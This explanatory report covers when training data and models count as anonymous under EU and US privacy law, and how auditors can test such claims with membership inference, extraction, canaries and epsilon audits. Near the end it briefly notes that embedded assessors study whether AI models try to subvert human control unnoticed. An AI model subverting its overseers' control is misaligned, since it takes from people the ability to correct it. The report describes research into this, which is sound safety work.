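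In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With enough noise to bring epsilon to 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass.

The noise added for differential privacy hides rare details, whether they are facts the developer wants the model to learn or phone numbers the developer wants kept out. This hardly matters for a keyboard, which mostly needs to predict common words, but it matters a great deal for a fraud or intrusion detector trained on metadata, because the rare events that the noise hides are the ones the detector is supposed to find.

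## When does the law treat such data, or a model trained on it, as non-personal?

Developers often call data "non-personal" after removing names, pooling records or adding noise. In the European Union, that is a legal claim, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous data. A developer that trains on anonymous data needs no legal ground for doing so, doesn't have to inform anyone, and can refuse requests for access or deletion. If the data was personal after all, the developer had all of these obligations from the start.

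The same test applies to content and metadata. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and its definition lists location data and online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. Metadata can also fall into the GDPR's most protected class, which includes information about health, religion and sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that records of website visits belong to this class if they reveal such facts about the visitor. The flow record of the household that contacted the alcohol helpline would probably belong to it too.

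### The binding test in the European Union

Under the GDPR's preamble, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering factors such as cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice applied the test to IP addresses that German government websites kept in their logs. The websites couldn't look up who was behind an address, but internet providers could, and German law gave the websites ways to get that information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. The court held that this was enough to make the addresses personal data in the websites' own logs.

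Under the same line of cases, a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it, if it is impossible in practice, or if it would take so much time, money and labor that the risk of identification is insignificant.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered pseudonymized data in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It collected comments from them, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the agency could match codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the agency should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.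 A lower court annulled that finding, and the Court of Justice set that court's judgment aside.

The court held that pseudonymized data can be personal for the agency but anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. However, the duty to inform people arises when an organization collects their data, so it depends on whether the collector can identify them. The agency therefore had to name Deloitte as a recipient, even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone.

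The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically. The ruling therefore also guides courts in cases against companies.

Suppose an internet provider sells a developer a year of traffic records, with codes such as "device 88" in place of the addresses, and keeps the key that links the two. The records may be non-personal data for the developer that trains on them. They are still personal data for the provider, which needs a legal ground for the sale and must inform its customers. They are also personal data for the developer if the times and destinations are enough to identify people without the key, as is often the case with phone location records.

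### How regulators would apply the test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* on July 7, 2026 to update a 2014 opinion. It took comments until October 30, according to its consultation page. The guidelines are a regulator's reading of the law and don't bind courts, even in final form.

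Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. One of the EDPB's examples is an advertising company that receives only browsing records labeled with codes derived from visitors' devices. Because the company uses the codes to profile people and choose their ads, the records are personal data for that company.

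The answer can therefore change with the holder. The table applies the draft to the invented "device 88" records.

| Who holds the records | Personal data for that holder? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The internet provider | Yes | It can match the code to a subscriber |
| A contractor analyzing them on the provider's instructions | Yes | The provider's abilities count as the contractor's |
| A research institute using them for its own purposes | Perhaps not | It depends on what the institute could realistically find out |
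| An advertising company that picks ads by the code | Yes | It singles out the household and treats it differently |
| The public, if the provider publishes them | Probably | Investigative journalists and neighbors count too |

A company that trains on its own customers' records is usually in the provider's position. If its account system still links each code to a name, removing names from the training table doesn't make that table anonymous for the company.

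The EDPB lists colleagues, partners, dishonest employees and cybercriminals among the people who might identify someone, though not all of them matter in every case. A data holder without the necessary skills, such as a business partner, can still count as able to identify people if it could easily pay someone to do it. The EDPB also cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. Cheap AI agents that can put names to location traces make it much harder to argue that identifying people would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB expects developers to reconsider whether data is anonymous as technology improves, because data that was once anonymous can become personal again.

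The EDPB gives contractual bans on identification less weight than legal ones. It generally assumes that people obey a legal ban unless there is evidence that they don't. It would accept a contractual ban only as a supplement to technical protection, partly because the parties can change or ignore the contract.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data is anonymous if it meets three technical criteria, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that a developer can either assume that everyone is equally capable of using any technique, which is simpler but stricter, or assess each likely holder separately. Data that fails a criterion needs further analysis but is not automatically personal.

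Detailed metadata, such as phone-location records, will often fail the first criterion. The developer would then have to show that nobody could realistically use an isolated record to distinguish the person behind it. If even a few people in a dataset remain identifiable and the developer doesn't separate their records from the rest, the EDPB treats the whole dataset as personal. This rule is hard to meet for usage logs, where a few heavy users may stand out even if everyone else blends in.

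#### Google's search data

The EDPB has already applied its views to a large set of usage records. Under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, Google's parent Alphabet must share anonymized data on rankings, searches, clicks and views with rival search engines. The European Commission, which enforces the act, asked the EDPB to comment on the protections it planned to require.

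Talus (2026), the board's chair, cautioned in its reply of May 5, 2026 that the measures might not be enough to anonymize data in other circumstances. Talus added that the measures concern only the users who generate the data, and that the GDPR still applies to other individuals. For instance, if someone searches for a neighbor by name, hiding the searcher's identity does not protect the neighbor.

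*EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the board called the click data highly unique but still accepted anonymization that relies partly on contracts. The lawyer's criticism has some merit, given what the board wrote about contracts two months later. But the recipients of Alphabet's data operate under a legal order that the Commission supervises, so the case offers little reassurance to a developer who has only a contract with its data supplier.

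### When a model counts as anonymous

In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024 on when a model trained on personal data may count as anonymous. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, must be insignificant, as must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries. The opinion applies this standard to every person in the training data, so showing that a model leaks little on average isn't enough.

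Regulators are to judge each model individually, starting with the developer's documentation, as *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* explains. Under the opinion, a regulator may look for:

- the developer's assessment of privacy risks and any advice from its data protection officer
- the steps it took during design and training to reduce the chance of identification, such as choosing sources carefully or using differential privacy
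- evidence that the model resists known attacks, including membership inference, attribute inference and extraction
- the documentation it gave to companies that use the model

If the documents don't show that the measures work, the regulator can find that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. The regulator doesn't have to extract anything from the model. A developer who has never tested a model is therefore in a weak position even if the model is harmless.

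A model can be anonymous even if the developer trained it unlawfully, because training on personal data requires a legal basis regardless of what the model retains. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, regulators might respond to unlawful training with fines, temporary limits on use, or orders to retrain the model or erase some or all of the dataset.

Like the draft guidelines, the opinion isn't legislation, but it carries more weight than ordinary advice. If a national regulator doesn't follow it, the board can settle the dispute with a decision that binds that regulator.

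France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, added more practical guidance in July 2025. It expects the provider of a model trained on personal data to analyze and document whether the GDPR applies to the model, which will normally include attacking the model to see whether personal data comes out. If the model fails these tests, the provider may still be able to show that the GDPR doesn't apply to a system built around it, for example because filters and limited access make extraction very unlikely. The provider has to test those safeguards too. That finding wouldn't cover the model on its own, so anyone who later publishes its weights would need a new assessment.

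The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Google can put an upper limit on what any membership test could detect from its English keyboard model, which is far stronger evidence than most developers have, but no regulator has said that the limit is low enough. It is also unclear how much membership inference matters when a developer trained on all its customers, because a successful test then reveals little about any one of them.

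A recommender built on usage records is easier to classify if it keeps a profile of each account. It holds personal data by design, because the company uses the profiles to treat customers differently.

### The proposed change to the EU definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One amendment would have specified in the GDPR's definition of personal data that information isn't personal for an organization that can't itself identify the person, even if another organization can. The information also would not have become personal for that organization merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person.

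The first part resembles the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, but the clause on later recipients goes further. The EDPB reads that judgment to mean that data becomes indirectly personal for a company that is reasonably likely to pass it to somebody who can identify the people in it. For example, a broker might hold coded browsing histories without the key and sell them to an advertiser that has customers' names. The broker would probably be handling personal data under current law, but under the proposal it could have argued that it wasn't.

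Supporters of the new definition want companies to answer for what they can do themselves. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have tended to treat purely hypothetical means of identification as legally relevant. Business federations from 11 countries, including Ireland, Spain and Poland, urged the EU's governments and Parliament to keep the definition, warning that dropping it would undermine one of the package's main simplifications (D9+ business federations, 2026).

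The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion announced on February 11, 2026 (EDPB, *Digital Omnibus*). They objected that a definition should describe what personal data is "instead of what it is not" (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymized data stops being personal, because that would let it alter the reach of the law. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed the removal of both ideas from a Council draft.

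Supporters are right that a small company can't easily know what others are able to do with its data. But with metadata, most of the risk comes from what others can do. Identifying people in the records usually requires someone else's data, as it did with the Netflix ratings, and a test that ignored later recipients would miss this risk.

The governments of the member states, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition and added wording on pseudonymization, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). An earlier draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), proposed a new Article 29a, which the Council's presidency described as moving the "reasonably likely" test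 from the preamble into the binding text. The article would also direct the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymization and anonymization.

None of this is law yet. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported on October 22 that negotiations would start once Parliament had agreed on its position. The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *Ranking* (2026), counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament to the privacy parts of the package, so the Commission's definition could still return in some form. The national leaders' target of finishing by the end of 2026 looks out of reach.

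### De-identified data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so "non-personal" has no single legal meaning there. Individual laws define de-identified data in their own ways. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining de-identification* that the purpose of de-identification is legal rather than technical, because the rules apply to data that identifies a person.

The health-privacy law HIPAA has the most mechanical test for when data stops being personal. A hospital or insurer can either remove 18 listed kinds of identifier or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The list includes IP addresses, web addresses and every part of a date except the year, so a flow record would lose much of what makes it revealing. But HIPAA mainly covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it wouldn't apply to an internet provider's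 records of who contacted a helpline.

#### The Avast order

Where no such law applies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, it announced a case against Avast over browsing data that the company had described as anonymous. Avast advertised its antivirus software and browser extensions as protection against online tracking. According to the FTC's complaint, these products also collected users' browsing data, which a subsidiary called Jumpshot sold to more than 100 companies between 2014 and 2020.

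Avast ran the data through software meant to remove identifying information, but the data still included the address of each page, the exact time of the visit, the type of device and browser, the city, and a persistent code for each browser. In a sample of 100 entries, the FTC found visits to a paper on breast cancer symptoms, a page partway through an application for student aid, and a dating site, with the member's ID in the link. Some of Jumpshot's contracts didn't prohibit buyers from re-identifying users, and the FTC considered the prohibitions in others too weak.

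Under the settlement, which the FTC finalized in June 2024, Avast paid $16.5 million and may not sell or license browsing data from its Avast-branded products for advertising. It also had to delete the data it had transferred to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms that Jumpshot had derived from it. The deletion duty applied because Avast had obtained the data unfairly, whether or not a model had memorized any of it.

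The FTC's order binds only Avast, which settled without a court ruling on the allegations, so the case doesn't define de-identification for anyone else. It does show what the FTC is prepared to demand. In 2024, the Czech privacy regulator fined Avast 351 million koruna (about €14 million) under the GDPR over the same trade. It found that Avast had passed on the pseudonymized browsing histories of about 100 million users while calling them anonymous.

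#### California's privacy and disclosure laws

California has the closest American equivalent to the EU test. The California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information as information that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or household, and its examples include browsing history, search history, IP addresses and location. Including households matters because internet records often can't show which family member was online. De-identified information is exempt if nobody could reasonably use it to infer something about a person, and if the business takes precautions, publicly promises not to re-identify it and binds recipients by contract. Atlassian's definition of the data it may use for training is similar.

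Since January 2025, the act has also stated that personal information can exist in metadata and in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". That wording would cover a traffic generator that repeats customers' addresses, but probably not a fraud detector that returns only a score, even if a membership test worked on it. California's wording therefore seems narrower here than the EDPB's opinion.

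California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to the public in California. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including its sources, the types and approximate number of data points, when it was collected, and whether they cleaned or modified it. They must also disclose whether the data includes personal information or aggregate consumer information, as the privacy act defines those terms.

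A developer whose usage records meet the state's definition of de-identified data could answer "no" to the question about personal information, and readers couldn't check the answer. The law doesn't require the developer to publish the records, explain its answer or test the model, and it sets no penalty of its own. The law also doesn't cover most models that companies train on metadata, because fraud detectors, demand forecasters and ordinary recommenders don't generate content. Generative systems used only for security are also exempt.

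## What tests could check a developer's claim that its training data was non-personal?

California's disclosure law requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information, but a developer who answers "no" doesn't have to support the answer. An auditor would have to check separately whether the training set held only metadata, whether that metadata was anonymous, and whether the trained model leaks it. The developer could be right about any of these and wrong about the others, and each calls for different tests and different access.

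| Claim | Test | What the tester needs | If the test finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training set held only metadata | Search every field for content and trace its origin | The training set and the code that built it | The model trained on content | The fields and rows examined held no content |
| The metadata was anonymous | Try to name people in the records | The training set, outside sources, and someone who can check the names | The records identify people | These testers failed with these sources |
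| The model doesn't leak it | Membership test | The model's scores, some training records, and similar records held back | The model reveals what was in the training set | This test failed on these records |
| | Extraction | Permission to query the model, and the training set for comparison | The model reproduces training records | These prompts drew out none |
| | Canaries | A chance to plant records before training | The model retains records like the canaries | It didn't visibly retain these canaries |
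| | Epsilon audit | Planted records and the developer's stated epsilon | The real epsilon is higher than stated | The audit doesn't contradict the stated figure |

All of these tests assume that the tester receives the data and model the developer used. Signed training records and verified hardware are two proposed ways to check that assumption.

### Searching the training set for content

The tester starts with a list of the columns and asks how the developer produced each one, because column names can mislead. A column called "page" may hold the words people typed into a search box, as the library address did, and a column of numbers may hold scores that software computed from messages. Only the code that built the table can show where such scores came from, so a tester who receives only the table can easily miss that they came from messages.

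The tester also has to look at rows, because descriptions of a dataset can be wrong. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that nearly all the sessions in a dataset widely used for research on encrypted traffic were unencrypted. If one row in 1,000 contains typed text, a random sample of 3,000 rows has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one row in a million does, the same chance requires a sample of about three million rows, which software must search. Software finds only the patterns it is programmed to look for, such as email addresses or long runs of letters. A tester can measure how much it misses by hiding a few hundred known phrases in a copy of the data and counting how many the software finds.

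This is the easiest of the three claims to confirm, because a tester who has the full training set and the code can examine every column.

### Trying to name the people in the records

Anonymity depends on whether someone could link the records to people, so the direct test is to try linking them. The developer draws a random sample of people from the dataset. Testers receive those people's records and try to identify them, using any outside sources that a realistic holder of the data could get. Someone who has the key that links codes to names then scores their answers, because testers can mistake a wrong name for a correct one, as the AI agents did in the Swiss experiment.

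The testers should also act as someone who knows the target, such as a colleague, by starting with a few true facts about each person, perhaps where the person was at two different times.

Counting unique records takes less work, since software can do it for the whole dataset, and it shows which people are most exposed. But it doesn't show how many people anyone could find again, let alone name. Nearly all the Firefox profiles limited to 100 popular sites were unique, yet few were matched to the right user.

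Correctly naming even one person casts serious doubt on the claim of anonymity, since a few identifiable people can make the whole dataset personal under the EDPB's draft guidelines. Failing to name anyone proves much less. If testers try 43 people and name none, the share of people who can be identified could still be almost 7 percent, or nearly 70,000 people in a dataset of a million. A random sample may also miss the people at greatest risk, so a careful test adds heavy users and people with rare destinations. A passing result goes out of date as data sources and tools improve.

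The rules on re-identification allow such a test. California's privacy act requires a business that holds de-identified data to promise not to re-identify it, but lets the business try in order to check its own de-identification. In the EU, a company that holds both the records and the key linking them to people doesn't need the test, because the records are personal data for that company regardless of the result.

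### Why a failed attack doesn't clear a model

Tests of the finished model can disprove a developer's claim that it retains nothing from its training data, but they can't confirm it. If a traffic generator outputs a flow record that matches a real household's in every field, down to the second and the byte, coincidence isn't a plausible explanation. When no such record appears, the tester knows only that these attempts failed.

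A tester whose 1,000 independent attempts all fail can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 0.3 percent. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. With n failed attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

At a success rate of 0.3 percent, someone who could send a million queries would still succeed 3,000 times. The attempts must also be independent, and a thousand prompts about the same ten households are closer to ten attempts than to a thousand. More seriously, the ceiling applies only to the attack and the records the tester tried. Rossi and colleagues improved a standard test, with very little extra computation, and found far more memorization in the same models.

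A test can also measure the wrong part of a record. Most tests give each record a single score, but Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, scored each token separately in texts that contained personal details. The two texts that looked most memorized overall scored high mainly because of ordinary words. Across the dataset, a text's overall score was not strongly correlated with the score of its private parts. An auditor who knows where the personal details are can check those tokens directly. In a flow record, the auditor would score the addresses and the exact start time separately from the port number, which is 443 in so many connections that a model could predict it without having trained on that record.

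Developers can still use membership tests as a warning system. *Quantifying Reidentification Risk for ML Models* (Agrawal and Book, 2025) describes how engineers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, use them to measure how vulnerable a classification model is to attack. They reason that detecting a record is a first step toward reconstructing it or identifying the person, so a model that resists detection should also resist reconstruction and identification. Developers can track the resulting figure across versions of a model. Its reliability depends on the membership test, so a developer who reports a low figure should also say which test produced it.

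### Membership tests as evidence against a developer

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a customer can't use a membership test to prove that a company trained a large commercial model on their records. They wrote with copyright lawsuits in mind, but the argument applies to any record.

A judge would need to know how often the test identifies a record as training data when the developer did not use it. Zhang and colleagues define this false-positive rate with a thought experiment. The developer collects a dataset that includes the record, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test identifies the record as training data if it was removed. To measure it, someone has to train comparable models without the record and run the test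 on them. Researchers can do this with small models, but an outsider testing a commercial model doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training method, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

#### Substitutes for the missing models

The usual substitute is to run the test on records that can't have been in the training set, such as articles published after the developer finished collecting data, and count the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues raise two objections.

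A membership test can seem reliable on other records and still fail on the disputed one, because that record may be unusual. Suppose half of all models trained without the disputed record fit it perfectly, while every model fits other unused records badly. A test that treats a good fit as proof of membership would produce no false positives on the other records, but it would produce one on the disputed record for half of the models trained without it.

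The other is that old and new texts differ. In one common benchmark, the texts from the training set are about events before 2017 and the rest are about events from 2023 on. A program that looks for dates could separate the two groups without querying the model. Debeshee Das and colleagues tested how well such programs do. According to *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026), membership tests on the initial training text of large language models did only marginally better than these "blind" baselines. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that the test detects membership. The same mistake is possible with telemetry, because later records contain newer browser versions and newly opened sites.

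Zhang and colleagues reject the two possible fixes. Researchers can choose comparison records that more closely resemble the training records, but the resulting test detects few of the records the model actually trained on and works for few kinds of data. Or an author can compare how well the model fits a published book with how well it fits drafts that nobody else has read. But published books get reviewed and quoted, so a model may fit the published version better without having trained on it.

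The last objection is weaker for metadata, since people don't usually review or quote flow records, but several companies may log the same event. If someone visits a clinic's website, the visit may appear in the clinic's log, the internet provider's records and an advertising company's database. If a test suggests that a model was trained on a record of the visit, that record could have come from any of them, so the test wouldn't show which company's data the developer had used.

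#### Records that resemble each other

A membership test can detect real memorization and still flag the wrong record. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that these tests often flag records that closely resemble a training record but were never in the training set. In their hypothetical court case, an auditor presents such a test, and the developer discredits the auditor by showing that the test also flags many records similar to the disputed one. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the tests can find a group of similar records that a model has memorized, but not which of them the developer used.

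Flow records contain many near-duplicates. A television that contacts the same server every evening produces almost the same record on Tuesday and Wednesday. An auditor can therefore more safely claim that the household's traffic was in the training set than that Tuesday's connection was, unless thousands of other households own the same television.

#### Replies to the argument

Makhija and colleagues, of Amazon's cloud business, argue that the tests do badly because they use only a model's final output. Their method records how a text changes the model's internal calculations from layer to layer, which gives 2,085 measurements per text for a model with about a billion parameters. A second program is trained on labeled examples to tell from these measurements whether a text was in the training data. The method reached an average AUC of 0.85 on models with up to about seven billion parameters.

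This doesn't answer the objection about false positives. The second program learned from four-fifths of a benchmark's texts and was scored on the rest, so it could have learned any difference between the two groups, including a difference in dates. At least one of the benchmarks has this problem with dates, although others were designed to avoid it. The method also needs full access to the model, which an accuser rarely has.

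The argument is much weaker against a developer's own audit. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes audits that a model's owner runs before release from claims that an outsider makes later. An owner can choose a thousand customers at random, leave them out of the training set, and count how often the test wrongly flags them. Because the choice is random, these customers don't differ systematically from those in the training set. A regulator that can demand the training set doesn't need a membership test, since it can search the set for the record. For an outsider without that power, the best use of a positive test may be to persuade a regulator to search the training set.

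### Planting random records before training

Zhang and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem, the most exact of which uses random numbers. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article it publishes, then later ranks all the possible numbers by how well a model fits them. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top k of N possible numbers is at most k/N. For example, it would rank among the best 10 of a billion by a coincidence of one in 100 million. Calculating this probability doesn't require retraining the model.

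Usage records often already contain random codes. The session code in the library address, 7f3a91, is one of 16,777,216 possible codes of that length. If the library's software chose it at random and a model scores it higher than all the others, the model almost certainly trained on a record that contained it. The test only works on a model that gives a score for each possible code, which a fraud detector may not do. It also fails if the developer deleted the codes before training, but then the model can't reveal them either.

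The other two kinds of evidence are a long passage extracted from the model, which would almost never match the original by chance, and a watermark. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a data owner hides in the data before release and later looks for in the model.

#### Choosing the canaries

A developer can plant many records, called canaries, and keep a matching set out of the training data for comparison. The choice of canaries limits what the test can reveal. For example, an Atlassian customer could invent a project name, mention it in a few chats and later see whether a shared model completes it. But the rule that drops rare phrases should remove the name before training. A pass would show that the filter works, but not whether the model reveals phrases common enough to get through it.

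The best canary also depends on what the company releases. Random strings work well when the tester can query the model, because they are hard to fit without memorizing them. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) covers the case of companies that fine-tune a language model on private text and release only the synthetic text it writes. Random strings worked poorly there, because a model that writes ordinary text rarely produces anything like them. Canaries that begin like the rest of the data and end in an unlikely way worked better, because they leave traces in the output. For synthetic traffic, this would suggest planting an invented household with ordinary evening habits and one unusual destination, rather than one with only bizarre records.

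Canaries have to be in the data before training starts, so an auditor who arrives after training has finished must either rely on random codes that happened to be in the records or ask the developer to train the model again.

### Measuring the epsilon that training achieved

A developer who uses differential privacy calculates epsilon from the amount of noise and the number of training steps. The calculation holds only if the software meets the assumptions behind it. The software apparently didn't in Chu and colleagues' work with NetShare, where a membership test exceeded the limit set by the stated epsilon. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues set out to test a published, supposedly private training program and showed with near certainty that it violated its privacy guarantee.

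An epsilon audit makes this measurable. Early versions needed hundreds or thousands of training runs, but in 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to do it with one. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, a tester who doesn't know the results examines the model and guesses how each coin landed, and may skip any canary that seems too uncertain.

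Before a tester sees the model, the odds that a canary is in the data are even. A model trained with differential privacy can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring the small allowance δ. So each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). A tester who does significantly better has shown that the real ε is higher than the developer stated.

| Stated ε | Highest possible share of right guesses | Right guesses in a row needed to refute the figure, at 95% confidence |
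|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 7 |
| 1 | 73% | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 24 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 166 |
| 8 | 99.97% | About 8,900 |

If a tester guesses 100 canaries and gets 90 right, epsilon is at least about 1.6 at the same confidence, which refutes a claimed epsilon of 1 but not 2. Large claimed values are almost impossible to refute this way, because the tester would have to guess thousands of canaries without a single error, even if the model had no protection. An epsilon of 8 guarantees so little that hardly any evidence could contradict it.

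The audit can only raise the estimate of epsilon. A low result may mean that the training was private or that the test was weak, and the result doesn't show which. Planting single flow records tests only the protection of single records. To check a promise that covers a household, the auditor has to plant whole invented households, each with months of traffic, and planting thousands of those is much harder.

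### Showing which data the developer used

A developer could pass any inspection of its dataset by giving the auditor a clean one and training on another. An ordinary training log doesn't prevent this. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* shows that a model's owner who is accused of training on a particular record can produce a log that omits it, by swapping in other records that would have had nearly the same effect on the model. The researchers built such logs for models trained on small sets of images. A log that a developer writes, or could rewrite, after the accusation is therefore poor evidence.

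A developer can make its claim easier to check by signing a cryptographic hash of the dataset and depositing it with a third party before training. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte, and it reveals nothing useful about the data. An auditor can later hash the dataset the developer provides. If the two hashes match, the dataset existed in exactly that form before training began.

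Inspecting a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it, or only on it. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed methods for checking this in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training and commits in advance to the random choices it will make. The auditor then repeats some stretches of the training to see whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. Computer chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept a close match, which leaves a little room for cheating.

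Repeating a few stretches of training will probably catch a large fraud but miss a small one. If an auditor repeats 20 of 1,000 stretches, chosen at random, and the developer slipped undeclared data into 100 of them, the auditor has an 88 percent chance of hitting at least one. If the developer used only one stretch, the chance is 2 percent, and one stretch may be enough to train on a few thousand sensitive records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud add a check that doesn't require repeating any training. For a short time, a model fits the data it has just processed unusually well, so a saved copy should fit the declared data from the latest stretch better than other data.

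Verified hardware would remove the need to repeat the training. The developer would train the model inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that Google uses for its keyboard. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program it ran, the hash of the data, and the resulting model. Google's system lets outsiders check what its programs may do with people's typing, but Google doesn't use it to show that the text is non-personal. Any such guarantee also depends on the security of the hardware.

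Both methods establish which files went into a model, but someone still has to check those files for content and try to identify the people in them. The methods also cover only the developer's own training, so a company that fine-tunes an open model can document its own data perfectly and still know nothing about the records its supplier used.

### What the new outside assessors may examine

Most of these tests need someone inside the company. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, began admitting outside assessors. Their arrangements show how much access a large developer will currently grant, although neither was set up to check privacy.

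In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, what it calls employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety-relevant information, including information about training, is too sensitive to publish, so the company gives evaluators deep access to its information and they can publish evidence and conclusions. That suggests METR may learn a good deal about how Anthropic trains its models, but it is less clear whether METR may open the datasets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and doesn't mention training data.

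Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data and information about its models' design, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Withholding customer data makes sense in a privacy audit because the evidence would be real people's records. The auditor could still report how many people it identified.

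An outside audit is harder to check when the developer can redact its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. A privacy audit on the same terms could report that a training set was anonymous without giving outsiders enough evidence to judge that conclusion.

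OpenAI's terms mention training data explicitly. The company named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In a passage quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI lists "training and evaluation data" among the resources that assessors receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. The access differs by assessor:

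- Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, gets "relevant training data" along with unreleased models and records of changes to training.
- METR gets records of the model's attempts at tasks during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce gets a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs during a six-week pilot that starts in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It may ask for more, and OpenAI decides.
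- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Some assessors may examine some training data for purposes OpenAI has agreed to. Those purposes concern alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, all about whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. An assessor studying these questions might come across customers' records, but is not assigned to count them or try to identify anyone.

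The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce has accepted no payment, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

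A privacy audit could borrow much of this. The rule on reporting refusals would be especially useful, because an outsider could then tell whether an auditor found no personal data or never received the table. The current arrangements do not task assessors with examining the training set for personal data, or let them hold back or plant records before training. Anthropic has set a December 15 target for proposing how governments could support such assessors, including what access they should have.
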